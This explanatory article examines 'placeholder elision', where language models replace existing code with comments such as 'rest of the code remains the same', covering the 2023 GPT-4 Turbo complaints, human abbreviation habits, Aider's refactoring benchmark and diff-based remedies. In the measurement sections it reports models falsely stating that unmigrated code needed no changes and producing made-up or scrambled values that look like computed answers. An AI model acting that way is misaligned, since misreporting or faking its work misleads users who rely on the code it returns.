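# Placeholder elision in AI-written code, and diff-based edit formats as a remedy

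## What placeholder elision is, and what it is not

Placeholder elision is a fault in how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, edit code. When a user asks for a small change to a file, the model writes out the part it changed and replaces the rest with a comment, usually some version of "rest of the code remains the same". This is harmless if a programmer only reads the answer, but if a program overwrites the old file with it, the code that the comment replaced is lost.

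Take `cart.py`, a file from an online shop. It has 300 lines, nearly all of them in one class, `Cart`, with methods for adding items, removing them, saving the cart and so on. One 12-line method, `total()`, works out what the customer owes. The user wants the result rounded to whole cents, which means changing one line, the last. A chat model may well answer like this:

```python
class Cart:
    def total(self):
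        """Return the price of the whole cart."""
        subtotal = 0
        for item in self.items:
            price = item.price * item.quantity
            if item.on_sale:
                price = price * 0.9
            subtotal += price
        if subtotal < 50:
            subtotal += self.shipping
        tax = subtotal * 0.20
        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)

    # ... rest of the code remains the same
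```

The new last line is correct. But if a program saves this answer as `cart.py`, the file will contain only these 15 lines, and about 285 of the original 300 will be missing. The damage is easy to overlook because Python ignores comments, so what is left is a valid class with one method, and the file loads without an error. The shop breaks later, when another file calls `add_item()` or when `total()` looks up `self.items`, a list that the lost constructor used to create.

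In *AI Started to be lazy, and diff is omitting code*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that the AI's answers contained "// … (rest of the component)" and that the editor then dropped the code the comment stood for.

### Tokens, output limits and coding tools

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. `cart.py` is about 3,000 tokens long, or ten per line. Each token takes time to produce and, on paid services, costs money. Returning the whole file to change one line takes about 3,000 tokens, while returning only the new method would take about 120.

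Models also have an output limit, a maximum number of tokens after which they stop whether or not they have finished. The limit depends on the model and on whoever runs it. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) ran four small code models on a laptop and allowed three of them 1,536 tokens per answer. The fourth, which writes out a long train of thought before it answers, got 8,192. `cart.py` would not fit within the smaller limit.

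A coding tool, such as Cursor, is a program that sends files to the model and edits them according to the model's answer. An answer that works for a person can fail when a coding tool applies it. A person who gets the 15-line answer in a chat window can find the old `total()` in their own copy of the file and paste the new one over it. The comment even helps them, since it confirms that nothing else has changed. A coding tool has only a rule for turning answers into files. Under the simplest rule, which is to overwrite the old file with the answer, the tool saves the comment in place of the code it stands for.

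The people who build coding tools know this. PromptHub, a prompt-sharing site, hosts a copy of the standing instructions for the model in Bolt, a coding tool. They require all the code "even if parts are unchanged" and forbid the comment "// rest of the code remains the same...".

### The definition

Placeholder elision occurs when a model writes a comment or other mark in place of existing code that its answer should have reproduced. Such a comment is called a placeholder comment.

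Programmers mostly speak of "lazy" models, a looser term that covers several faults with different consequences. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, an article from the makers of an open-source command-line coding tool, gives two examples of lazy comments: "…add logic here…" and "…include original method body…". The first leaves new code unwritten, while the second replaces code that already existed.

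Undone new work is a stub. Suppose the user asks for a method that the shop has never had:

```python
    def apply_coupon(self, code):
        # TODO: implement coupon logic
        pass
```

In Python, `pass` does nothing. The user still has no coupon method, but the other 300 lines are intact. Stubs are common in the output of small models. Mahmud and colleagues asked four of them to write C++ from requirements documents, and the models left more than a quarter of their functions as stubs. That count includes empty functions and functions that only print a message or return a constant, so a stub doesn't have to contain a comment.

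Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, studied where stubs come from by giving openly available models the heading and description of a Python function and letting them continue the text. Of 21 models, 11 began at least a tenth of the functions with a comment such as "# Your code here". With a single stubbed function placed above the task, 20 of 24 models put off the work on at least 96% of tasks, nearly always copying the exact form of the stub above. Inability does not explain all of this, since one small model solved 7.3 percentage points more of the tasks when the researchers blocked such openings, though most models gained little. The effect disappeared when models answered freely in a chat format. Complaints about elision come largely from chat answers and from tools built on chat models, so this kind of copying is weak evidence about why elision happens, and a remedy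 for stubs may not reduce elision.

Truncation looks different again. Here the model was returning all of `cart.py` and ran into its output limit:

```python
    def remove_item(self, sku):
        for item in self.items:
            if item.sku ==
```

No mark stands for the missing part; the text just stops. Truncation is usually easy to catch, because half a statement is not valid Python and any parser (the component that works out a program's structure) will reject it. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) put numbers on this for CodeGen, an early family of code models, with a limit of 256 tokens. Some 7 to 8% of the completions failed to parse, mostly because they broke off at the end, while other syntax errors affected only about 0.1 to 0.2%. The 15-line `cart.py` would pass the same check. (So would a truncated file, if the output happened to stop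 at the end of a statement.)

In silent deletion, finally, existing code vanishes and no comment marks the spot:

```python
    def add_item(self, item):
        self.items.append(item)

    def total(self):
        """Return the price of the whole cart."""
```

In the original, `remove_item()` stood between these two methods. *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, a post by erdem_inaga on Google's developer forum, describes the same pattern, in which the user asks for a few added lines and the proposed change also removes large unrelated blocks, mostly in Python files. Searching such a file for suspicious comments won't reveal the deletion, so it has to be compared with the old version. An elision in the answer can also become a silent deletion in the file if the coding tool discards both the placeholder comment and the code it stands for.

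### Hard cases

Python makes trouble for any definition that relies on three dots, because in Python `...` is legal code. Programmers write it as the body of a function that is deliberately empty. If `cart.py` already contained such a function and the answer repeats it, the model has copied the file correctly. If `...` is the body of a function the user has just asked for, it is a stub. And if the old `remove_item()` had a working body and comes back as

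```python
    def remove_item(self, sku): ...
```

then the model has elided the body, without any comment. This is why the definition includes "or other mark".

A comment is an elision because code is missing, however the comment is phrased, so wording is not a reliable test either. In koda_core, part of the source code of a coding tool, the file *validate.rs* checks for what its programmers call omission placeholders. It looks for 14 phrases, among them "rest of code" and "unchanged methods", and the phrase must come before the three dots. The comment in the `cart.py` answer has its dots in front and says "rest of the code", so the check would miss it.

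A comment that was already in the file is not elision either. If line 210 of `cart.py` reads `# TODO: support gift cards`, a model that returns the complete file should include that line. Similarly, if an earlier, botched edit replaced code with a placeholder comment, a model that now repeats the comment is only reproducing what it received. Nobody can therefore identify elision for certain without the original file. koda_core compares the old passage with the new one and rejects only placeholders that the old passage did not contain.

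A harder case arises when code has to move. The user asks the model to take `total()` out of the class and make it a function of its own, and the model writes:

```python
def cart_total(cart):
    # ... original body of total() ...
```

This is elision, even though no function named `cart_total` existed before, because its body already existed further up the file and the task was to move it. The harm depends on the rest of the answer. If the model has also deleted the old method, as the user wanted, the body is now in neither place. Aider built its benchmark for lazy coding from tasks of this kind. A stub can also be mistaken for elision. If a user asks for a completely new way of computing the total and the model replaces the old body with "new tax logic goes here", working code is lost, but the placeholder is a stub because the answer was never supposed to reproduce that code.

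Whether an abbreviated answer counts as elision also depends on what the user or the tool asked for. Someone who asks in a chat window how to round the total, and plans to type in the change by hand, is better served by 15 lines than by 300. Even people who detest placeholders make exceptions. The user who opened the forum thread *The last Experimental was WAY better at coding* begs Google to train its models not to use placeholders, but adds that they are fine if a user asks for them. In another thread there, *Suggestion for model improvement*, the exception is for sketching a design. Some coding tools request placeholder comments on purpose, then have a second model merge the abbreviated answer into the file, though mistakes in the merge can still lose code. In all these cases the text may be identical to the harmful `cart.py` answer, so a bare count of placeholder comments in chat answers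 would overstate the problem.

### The complaints of 2023 and OpenAI's response

The fault became widely known through GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in preview in early November 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* dates developers' complaints that ChatGPT had become lazy and wrote incomplete code to that November and December. Not all of the laziness was elision. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* quotes an answer in which ChatGPT had a long list of products to extract into a file but offered a single entry "as a template" and left the rest to the user. The answer was annoying, but it didn't remove any working code.

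OpenAI replied on 8 December through ChatGPT's account on X. "We haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional," OpenAI (2023) wrote, adding that model behavior can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post that day, which Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reprinted, OpenAI ruled out the idea that the model had changed itself. It said that differences in behavior could be subtle, with perhaps only some prompts giving worse results, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice. In further posts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company described training as an "artisanal, multi-person effort" in which two runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different behavior.

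None of this identifies the cause. If the model had not changed since 11 November, GPT-4 Turbo most likely had the habit from the start, and people noticed it as they used the model more. The best-known theory among users was that the model had learned from human writing to do less work in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* mentions one developer's finding that answers were 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May, but calls the theory unproven. Even if the 5% difference is real, a slightly shorter answer is not necessarily missing code.

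OpenAI tried to fix the problem with a new preview model, gpt-4-0125-preview, on 25 January 2024. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes the model as more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task", but gives no measurements. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, repeated the message in early February.

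The January model did not end the laziness. OpenAI released the next version that April, and Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* ranked it the laziest of all the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin". Aider kept the November preview as its default. The problem has persisted with newer models. Version 0.31.0 of Google's coding tool Gemini CLI, released on 27 February 2026, includes a fix to "prevent omission placeholder deletions" when its model edits or writes files (Gemini CLI, 2026).

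## The human habit of showing only the code that changed

Programmers were replacing code with dots and comments long before language models did. One explanation of placeholder elision starts from that fact. It treats the placeholder comment as a human convention that models have picked up and now use with the wrong reader. The argument has four steps:

1. When people show code to other people, they leave out what the reader already has.
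2. Language models train on a great deal of text written this way.
3. A chat resembles one person answering another, so it calls up the same style.
4. When a coding tool saves the answer to disk, nobody puts the omitted code back.

Nobody disputes that coding tools have replaced working code with placeholder comments, and there is good evidence that people abbreviate code for each other. There is much less evidence that models abbreviate *because* people do.

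### Why the omission works between people

If the owner of `cart.py` had asked a colleague instead of a model how to round the total, the colleague would probably have sent back one line and the name of the method it belongs in. The philosopher Paul Grice described the general rule in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and one of his maxims for doing so, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Sending back all 300 lines would break this maxim by giving too much. The reader would have to hunt for the changed line and might wonder whether other lines had changed too.

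Because both sides expect cooperation, a colleague who receives only one method infers from the omission that the rest of the class stays the same. A simple coding tool does not make this inference. Until it overwrites `cart.py`, it has access to all 300 lines on disk, just as the user does, but it has no rule for copying them into the new file. The exchange with this tool therefore requires the whole file, so the 15-line answer breaks the first half of the maxim.

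Ying and Robillard (2014), in *Selection and Presentation Practices for Code Example Summarization*, recorded programmers reasoning about their readers in this way. They asked 16 programmers to shorten examples from Android's documentation to three lines each while thinking aloud. Twelve replaced blocks of code with dots or a comment. One explained that without the dots "it's less clear there's other stuff in there". Seven left out whole methods, and six of those seven put a comment in their place, such as "same for negative click". Several dropped code they expected the reader to know already, and one dropped error handling because the reader's editor would flag it if it was missing.

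Because the three-line limit forced everyone to cut something, the experiment shows how programmers abbreviate but not how often they choose to. Four participants thought a summary should still compile, and one of them admitted to copying and pasting snippets from the web. Even between people, the convention depends on the reader to fill in what was left out.

### How much human-written code is incomplete

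Researchers have studied Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the most. In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) extracted 3 million snippets from accepted answers and tested whether they worked unmodified. Of the Python snippets, 76% parsed but only 26% ran, and the most common runtime error was a name that the snippet never defined. Of the Java snippets, 4% parsed and 1% compiled.

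Those rates exaggerate the amount of omission. The researchers counted everything that the site's users had formatted as code, including single words in running text. Java also requires every statement to be inside a class, so a valid line fails to compile on its own. Even when *Optimising the Fit of Stack Overflow Code Snippets into Existing Code* (2020) placed each of 6,954 snippets inside an empty class and main function, only 327, or about 5%, compiled. Some of the others had typing errors or missing semicolons, and some used variables and types that they did not declare. A failure to compile therefore doesn't show that the snippet's author left something out for the reader's convenience.

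In *Understanding Stack Overflow Code Fragments*, Treude and Robillard (2017) had annotators check 120 Java fragments from the site, and 57 were clearly missing other code that a reader would need to understand them. None of the 40 fragments from Kode Java, a curated tutorial site, had this problem, so the habit varies a good deal with where people publish. The Stack Overflow figure may understate how often people omit code when they show edits to a file, because the researchers excluded answers that referred to the asker's own code, where the reader already has the rest.

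Yang and colleagues did include such answers. They read 50 Python snippets that ran and had more than one line, and found that 12 were correct but incomplete. In the example they print, a programmer's objects all share the same lists by mistake, and the accepted answer supplies only a corrected constructor, which the asker has to put into the class. This answer is much like the `cart.py` one, except that it has no comment in place of the missing methods.

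Explicit marks are less common. In *A Qualitative Study*, Weeraddana (2022) examined 598 highly rated Stack Overflow answers on JavaScript, Java and Python and found placeholders in 95, or 16%. These placeholders included comments, dots and Python's `pass`. But Weeraddana defines a placeholder as something the reader must remove or replace, such as "put your dependent JS here", so most of them are closer to stubs than to elision.

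Tutorials provide a better match. Head, Jiang and colleagues analysed 200 tutorials that many other websites link to in *Composing Flexibly-Organized Step-by-Step Tutorials from Linked Source Code, Snippets, and Outputs* (2020). Of these tutorials, 83% had at least one fragment that could not stand alone, and 44% had gaps for readers to fill with their own code or in a later step. In 13%, the writer had used a mark such as "..." to hide code from an earlier snippet. This is placeholder elision by people, since the mark stands in for code the reader has already seen. The median tutorial contained 11 snippets, so the share of snippets with such a mark is probably much smaller than 13%.

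There is little evidence about this habit in code review, where programmers comment on each other's changes before accepting them. In the survey for *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023), 36 practitioners described when reviewers offer snippets, and nine mentioned code that worked but could be better. Their answers explain why reviewers write snippets but not how complete the snippets are.

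Together, these studies support the first step of the argument, with one qualification. People very often show only part of the code, but they usually don't mark the omission, because a lone method on a forum is obviously a fragment. The comment "rest of the code remains the same" appears in the less common case where the writer also shows the file's outline.

### From training text to chat answers

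There is some direct evidence that such text ends up in training data. According to Weeraddana, researchers train code-generating models on pairs of Stack Overflow questions and solutions, and some collect these pairs by taking entire code blocks from the answers, including any dots and placeholder comments. This evidence concerns specialised research models. OpenAI has not published what it trained GPT-4 Turbo on, although it would be surprising if a general model had seen no forum answers or tutorials. OpenOxide's *Edit Formats*, a technical guide to how coding tools apply changes, states as fact that models learn "# ..." from code examples in which it is a common placeholder, but offers no experiment in support.

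Models also train on complete source files, which complicates the argument. In *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*, the company behind the Cursor editor guesses that models have seen more full files than diffs, especially in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If models simply reproduced the most common form of code, they would write out whole files. The guess doesn't refute the convention account, since a forum fragment is not a diff, and what matters is how people *answer questions* about code. But it does mean that exposure to abbreviated code can't be the full explanation. Something else must make the model favour the style of a forum answer over that of a source file.

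The chat setting is a likely cue for this habit, because a message that contains a file and a request looks a lot like a forum question. Aider's developers apply similar reasoning to diffs, which they suggest make a model write as if for a program, but they did not test this interpretation of their results separately. One finding appears to conflict with this explanation: the stubs that Zhang and colleagues studied disappeared when models answered in a chat format. But those tasks called for new functions, so the reader had no existing code and the convention gives no reason to expect an abbreviated answer.

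A fairly small experiment could test whether a model leaves out unchanged code because it assumes a person will read the answer. It would use one model and one set of editing tasks, and every prompt would ask for the complete file. Half the prompts would add that a colleague will read the answer, and the other half would add that a program will overwrite the file with it. If the assumption matters, the second group should produce fewer placeholder comments.

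### Differences between models, and post-training

In 2024 Cursor noticed that in chat, Anthropic's Claude models wrote thousands of lines of code, while GPT-4 left code out and marked the gaps with dots or comments. Cursor credited post-training for Claude's better results at rewriting files.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the convention account. Both companies' models answered in a chat, and both were presumably trained on a lot of the same public web text. If forum text and a chat setting were enough to cause elision, Claude should have elided too. A more modest version is still possible, in which models learn the pattern from human text and post-training determines how often they use it.

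Models might also pick up the convention in post-training. Companies commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the ones those people prefer. Someone who reads two answers about `cart.py` in a browser may well prefer the 15 lines to the 300, for the reason Grice gave. The model would then learn to abbreviate from its raters, even if it had learned nothing from forum answers. Cursor presents no evidence on what either company rewarded, so this explanation remains a guess, as does Cursor's own.

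### Saving tokens

A rival explanation, which comes up in *Using LLMs for Library Migration* (Islam, Jha and colleagues, 2025), is that models leave code out to keep their answers short. A library is a package of ready-made code, and migration means rewriting a program to use a different library. The study gave three models (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) the original files from 314 migrations that developers had carried out in real Python projects. The prompt told the models to change nothing unrelated to the migration.

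The models, Llama in particular, still sometimes removed parts of files that had nothing to do with the old library. Such deletions caused many of the failures in the projects' own tests. Islam and colleagues "speculate" that Llama deleted code to shorten its output because of token limits.

They describe silent deletion, which is only indirect evidence about placeholder comments. It resembles the human habit in one respect, because the missing code didn't need to change. But a person who sends a fragment relies on the reader to recognize it as one. A file that looks complete but is missing code gives the reader no such clue, and the human convention doesn't explain why a model would produce it.

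The two OpenAI models had a different fault. With large files, they often migrated the first part and then wrongly stated that the rest needed no changes. This closely resembles a placeholder comment, but someone who follows the convention writes "the rest is unchanged" after working out that the rest *should* be unchanged. The models stopped with the job half done, which a tendency to keep answers short would explain better than the convention does.

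It is less clear how a model would save tokens on purpose. The migration prompt did not mention an output limit, though Llama did run into one. It had 8,192 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and in 132 of the 314 migrations it failed to return every file, nearly always because of this limit. But hitting a limit truncates the answer. To leave out code in advance, the model must already tend towards shorter answers, and it would have to get that tendency from training, which makes the token-saving explanation a special case of the post-training one.

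Elision becomes more frequent as the code gets longer, but this fits both explanations, because a longer file takes more tokens and also contains more code that the reader already has. New code would be a better test. If models elide to save tokens, they should abbreviate a new 300-line file as readily as an existing one, whereas if they follow the human convention, they should write the new file in full because the reader has never seen it. The convention therefore can't explain the stubs that Mahmud and colleagues found in new code, though either saving tokens or a lack of ability might.

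### Omission against instructions

Models also abbreviate code even when their instructions forbid it. In Aider's search/replace format, the model quotes the old passage and supplies a new one. The prompt requires the quotation to be an unbroken run of lines from the file, but OpenOxide reports that weaker models still shorten it with dots. Aider's developers also tried prompts asking models to be "tireless and diligent", but these helped less than changing the edit format.

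In another test, Aider's makers combined several emotional appeals that users had been sharing and that were said to cure laziness. They told the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. A user without hands can't easily paste a method into a file, so a writer who cared about the reader's needs would supply the complete code. Scores on Aider's benchmark for lazy coding fell instead. The prompt mixed too many appeals to show which of them lowered the scores, but the result doesn't support the idea that models work out how much code the reader needs.

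These results contradict one reading of the convention account, in which the model itself applies the maxim of quantity. A cooperative writer following that maxim would supply every line once a user asked for it. The results are compatible with another reading, in which models reproduce a pattern from text written by people who were applying the maxim, since a learned pattern can persist when the reason for it is gone. If so, explaining the situation to the model should help less than asking for a kind of output in which the pattern doesn't normally occur.

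### An experiment on the training data

The causal claim is still an inference from the resemblance between what models and people leave out. Neither Aider's makers nor Islam and colleagues changed a model's training to see whether elision changed with it. Cursor came closer when it fine-tuned openly available models to merge a chat answer into a file by writing out the whole file. Its best model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo, but the scores covered every kind of mistake, and Cursor did not train a matching model on abbreviated answers.

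A proper test would take three copies of an open model that has had no post-training and train each to edit files on request. The first would be trained on answers in which placeholder comments replace the unchanged code, the second on complete files, and the third on complete files small enough to make its answers as short as the first copy's. The researchers would then ask each copy to return long, unfamiliar files and compare the results with the originals. If only the first copy left out code, the placeholder text itself would be responsible. If the third did too, training on short answers would be enough to cause elision, which would support the token-saving explanation.

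To test whether forum answers and tutorials influence elision, researchers could continue pretraining two copies of a model, one on text with abbreviated code and one on text without it, and then give both the same post-training. If the copies elided code equally often, the human examples would matter little. The second set of texts would be hard to prepare, because most code fragments that people write don't mark what was left out. A filter that looked for dots and stock phrases would miss many of them.

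## How elision is measured

Elision has to be measured before anyone can test an explanation or a remedy for it. There are four main ways to do this. A program can count placeholder comments, compare the size of the code's syntax tree before and after the edit, or compare the length of the output with the length it should have. A person can also read the answer.

The four methods can disagree about the same answer. Suppose the class in `cart.py` has a 20-line method, `shipping_zone()`, that works out a delivery zone from a postcode. The owner wants to move it out of the class and make it a function of its own. The model deletes the method from the class, body and all, and adds only this at the bottom of the file:

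```python
def shipping_zone(postcode):
    # same body as the old method
    pass
```

### Counting placeholder comments

One of Aider's counts is the number of new comments containing "...". That number would be zero here because the comment has no dots.

A better search pattern helps, and researchers can check its accuracy against labeled examples. For their study of stubs, Zhang and colleagues had one person and two language models label 213 distinct opening lines of functions. Their pattern matched the majority label on 209 lines and found 77 of the 80 that deferred the work. All four errors involved whether a comment only promised later work or had some useful content. But the first line of an unwritten function is easy to search because models use a few stock forms there. Elision can occur anywhere in a file, and the comment may describe whatever code is missing.

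Searching for a narrow pattern can miss nearly all elisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) tested three inexpensive models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) on writing Java methods to solve 992 mathematical puzzles. Only 3 of the 7,593 methods contained a TODO marker, but a program that traced the source of each method's answer found that 2,913 (38%) did not compute it at all. In 317 of those, the model had made up a value and admitted in a comment that it was a placeholder or that the real calculation was still to come. The rest had no such comment. For 792 puzzles, GPT-5.4 mini used a function that scrambled the puzzle's number into a plausible-looking answer, which was never correct.

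These were stubs, because the models had no existing code to reproduce. But a comment count has the same weakness with existing code, and it can't detect silent deletion.

### Comparing syntax trees and lengths

A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, called nodes. Python's parser turns `price = price * 0.9` into eight nodes, including one for the assignment, one for the multiplication and one for the number. Comments are left out, so their wording does not affect the tree.

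Suppose the old `shipping_zone()` had 150 nodes and the new version has four: the function, its argument list, the argument `postcode`, and `pass`. The task was only to move the code, so the function should have stayed roughly the same size, and the drop shows that its body is missing. The same comparison would catch a silent deletion.

Small omissions are harder to catch because a function may need minor changes after a move, so a program that compares trees has to allow some difference. If it allowed 10%, the model could drop 15 nodes, or about two short statements, without failing. The program also needs an expected size for the result, which is easy to set for a move but hard for a request to "simplify this method". The comparison works only if the file parses.

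Checking output length requires no parser and works for any language. The 15-line answer to the request for rounding was 5% as long as the file it was supposed to replace, so a length check would easily catch it. But losing `shipping_zone()` shortens the 300-line file by only 17 lines, or about 6%, and many legitimate edits shorten a file by more. Length also can't distinguish elision from truncation, although most model providers report whether an answer stopped because it reached the output limit.

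### Human reading

A person who compares the answer with the original code can recognise a placeholder comment in any wording, such as "same body as the old method". They can also notice when a whole method has disappeared without a comment, and judge whether the missing code should have been there.

Comparing thousands of long files with their originals by hand is slow, and a tired reader will skim the parts that look unchanged, which is where silent deletions are. Human reading is therefore most useful for checking an automatic count on a sample, as Zhang and colleagues did.

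### Aider's refactoring benchmark

The best-known test for elision uses syntax trees. Aider already had a benchmark of 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a site for practising programming, but most needed only a few dozen lines of code. GPT-4 Turbo usually elided code in only two or three, which were the longest and involved refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does.

Aider therefore built a new benchmark out of large files and refactoring tasks. A program scanned nine popular open-source Python repositories for methods that met three conditions:

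- The method has at least 100 to 250 nodes, so that there is a substantial body to leave out.
- Its class contains at least twice as much code as the method itself.
- The method never uses `self`, the name through which Python code refers to the object it belongs to, so it can leave the class without changes.

`total()` would not qualify because it has only about 80 nodes and uses `self` to look up the items in the cart. The scan produced 89 tasks, each based on one source file. In one task, the model has to turn the `_set_csrf_cookie` method of the `CsrfViewMiddleware` class into a top-level function (one outside any class), keep its name, and update any calls to it.

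After the edit, a test makes four checks:

1. The file is still valid Python.
2. A top-level function with the right name exists.
3. This function has about as many nodes as the old method had.
4. The class still exists, and it has shrunk by about the number of nodes in the method.

The `shipping_zone()` answer would pass every check except the third. Without `pass`, it would fail the first, since Python does not accept a function whose body is only a comment. If the model had moved the method correctly but replaced the rest of the class with "other methods unchanged", the answer would fail the fourth check because the class would have shrunk too much.

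None of the checks runs the code. If the model did not update the calls to the method, the answer would pass and the program would crash later. The checks would also miss a `<` changed to a `>`, because the number of nodes stays the same. They cover only the class and the new function, so a model could delete everything else in the file and still pass. However, a model that moved the method and sensibly shortened it might fail.

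Aider calls the test "a basic sanity check" that the model did the job by cutting and pasting. It reports that the results correlate well with the number of new comments containing "...", but does not say how strongly.

### Why a low score does not always mean laziness

A model's score is the share of tasks on which it passes all the checks. The failure rate is not an elision rate, as Aider's own figures show. In its first test of GPT-4 Turbo, with the search/replace format Aider used at the time, the model scored 20%, so it failed about 71 of the 89 tasks. It wrote lazy comments on only 12. Even if it failed all 12, about 59 failures have some other explanation, such as silent deletion, an unusually worded placeholder or an edit that Aider could not apply.

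Size limits lower the score too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, and 28% of the files were too large for it, so it could not have scored more than 72% even if it had copied all the others in full.

Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, often wrote so much code that it reached its output limit of 4,000 tokens and stopped partway. When Aider let the model continue over several responses and joined them together, the model's score rose from 55.1% to 64.0%, or from 49 tasks to 57. Anyone who had taken the first score as a measure of laziness would have wrongly concluded that the model was leaving out code.

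Some of the gain may have other causes. The same release of Aider also included an instruction for Sonnet to quote less unchanged code, which would by itself have kept some answers under the limit. Scores also vary between runs. In Aider's original article, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo scored 61% with unified diffs, but *Refactoring leaderboard* (Gauthier, 2025) lists the same model at 50.6% with the same format, a difference larger than Sonnet's improvement. Truncation was clearly a problem for Sonnet, but the benchmark doesn't show exactly how many tasks Sonnet failed because of it.

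This also affects Aider's verdict that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision was by far the laziest of its family. The model scored 34% in April 2024, and Gauthier's leaderboard lists the January preview at 33.7%, so the two are practically tied. Only the November preview's score differs from the model's by a large margin.

The leaderboard also shows how often each model followed the edit format correctly. GPT-4 Turbo with Vision did so on 30.7% of the tasks with unified diffs and 6.8% with search/replace blocks. Its score dropped to 21.4% with search/replace blocks, so some of its failures were probably formatting errors. Correct formatting is only loosely related to the score, because Aider accepts some imperfect edits and asks the model to correct others. Gemini 1.5 Pro used the correct format on 7.9% of the tasks but completed 49.4%.

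High scores are easier to interpret. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 92.1% of the tasks, so it can't have elided the method's body on more than a few of them.

### GPT-4o and the Linux kernel

*LLMigrate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how elision depends on the length of the code, which Aider's benchmark does not show. The study used GPT-4o to translate parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

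The paper counts a translation as lazy if the model completely replaces or skips any substantial block of code, including by silent deletion or with a placeholder comment. It does not define "substantial" or specify whether a person or a program made the judgment. Translation is also a borderline case of elision, because the function exists in C but not yet in Rust, so a comment in its place is somewhat like a stub.

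GPT-4o was lazy in 1.67% of translations of fewer than 200 lines and in 47.4% of those of about 700 lines. Liu and colleagues do not report how many translations these percentages are based on, but the samples could be quite small, since one case in 60 would give the first figure and nine in 19 the second.

They give more detail about three complete modules: a sorting routine, a collection of mathematical functions, and ramfs, a file system that keeps files in memory. For these modules, the rate is the share of functions the model did not translate completely.

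| Module | Functions | Lines of C | Lazy, whole module at once | Lazy, one function at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 12 | 291 | 25% | 0% |
| ramfs | 21 | 637 | 76.67% | 0% |
| math | 18 | 809 | 32.22% | 5.56% |

That makes 51 functions in all. Two of the rates for whole modules don't correspond to a whole number of functions (32.22% of 18 is 5.8), so they are presumably averages over several runs, though Liu and colleagues mention none. The math module was the longest, but GPT-4o left out less than half as large a share of it as of ramfs, so length isn't the only cause. The functions in ramfs depend on more code elsewhere in the kernel, which may have made them harder to translate.

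The last column shows the effect of their remedy, a tool also called LLMigrate. It splits a module into functions and sends them to GPT-4o one by one, then reassembles the Rust functions into a module. Each prompt includes declarations of the other functions and variables the code uses, but not their full bodies, because a longer prompt might make the model omit code again. Only one function in the math module still came back incomplete.

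LLMigrate also re-prompts GPT-4o when a translation contains syntax errors and passes compiler errors back to the model for repair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. But retries are unlikely to explain the improvement, since Liu and colleagues found that retries on long functions tended to produce incomplete code that passed the checks only superficially.

Automatic checks can make elided code look good, because missing code contains no errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared three models on changes to open-source projects. Qwen3-Coder had only one syntax or semantic error, while the other two had 40 and 45, but it returned empty or partial code for 44 of the changes.

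### Counts for models of 2025 and 2026

Gauthier last updated the refactoring leaderboard in April 2025, but its newest models date from 2024. For later models, the nearest equivalent is Aider's "polyglot" benchmark. *Aider Polyglot*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the benchmark consists of 225 of the hardest Exercism problems in six programming languages. The model gets two attempts at each problem and sees the test results after the first. Aider reports lazy comments separately from badly formatted answers and from cases where the model ran out of space in its context window.

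The published results contain almost no lazy comments. Of 50 entries that Aider ran between December 2024 and May 2025, 47 have a count of zero. These include all 15 that used the whole-file format, in which a placeholder comment would do the most damage. The other three have 15 lazy comments between them.

Fourteen of those 15 come from two pairs of models, DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (six) and QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 Coder (eight). In each pair, the first model worked out the change and the second wrote the edits. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B had a count of zero when they worked alone. Perhaps they abbreviated more when describing a change for another model to carry out, but a third pair, o3 with GPT-4.1, had no lazy comments.

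The zeros are weak evidence that newer models have stopped eliding code. Exercism problems mostly ask for new code in short files, and even GPT-4 Turbo rarely elided code under those conditions. The benchmark's documentation also does not define a lazy comment. If Aider reused a pattern written for Python, where comments start with `#`, it would miss lazy comments in the other five languages, which use `//`.

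Most counts from 2026 are of stubs. Zhang and colleagues tested small open models and found that, when continuing a file rather than answering in a chat, Gemma4-4B began 38.4% of its functions with a placeholder comment and Qwen3.5-4B began 6.7%. Adikari and Herath also found large gaps that no comment marked. Claude Haiku 4.5, used through Cursor, skipped puzzles 101 to 200 under both versions of the prompt. The gaps came in long unbroken runs, which suggests that the model or the tool lost whole batches of work rather than skipping individual puzzles because they were hard.

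Neither study measured how often a current model replaces existing code in a long file with placeholders. Google's February 2026 fix to Gemini CLI suggests that this still happens, but not how often. Running Aider's 89 refactoring tasks and sorting the failures by cause would be a reasonable way to find out.

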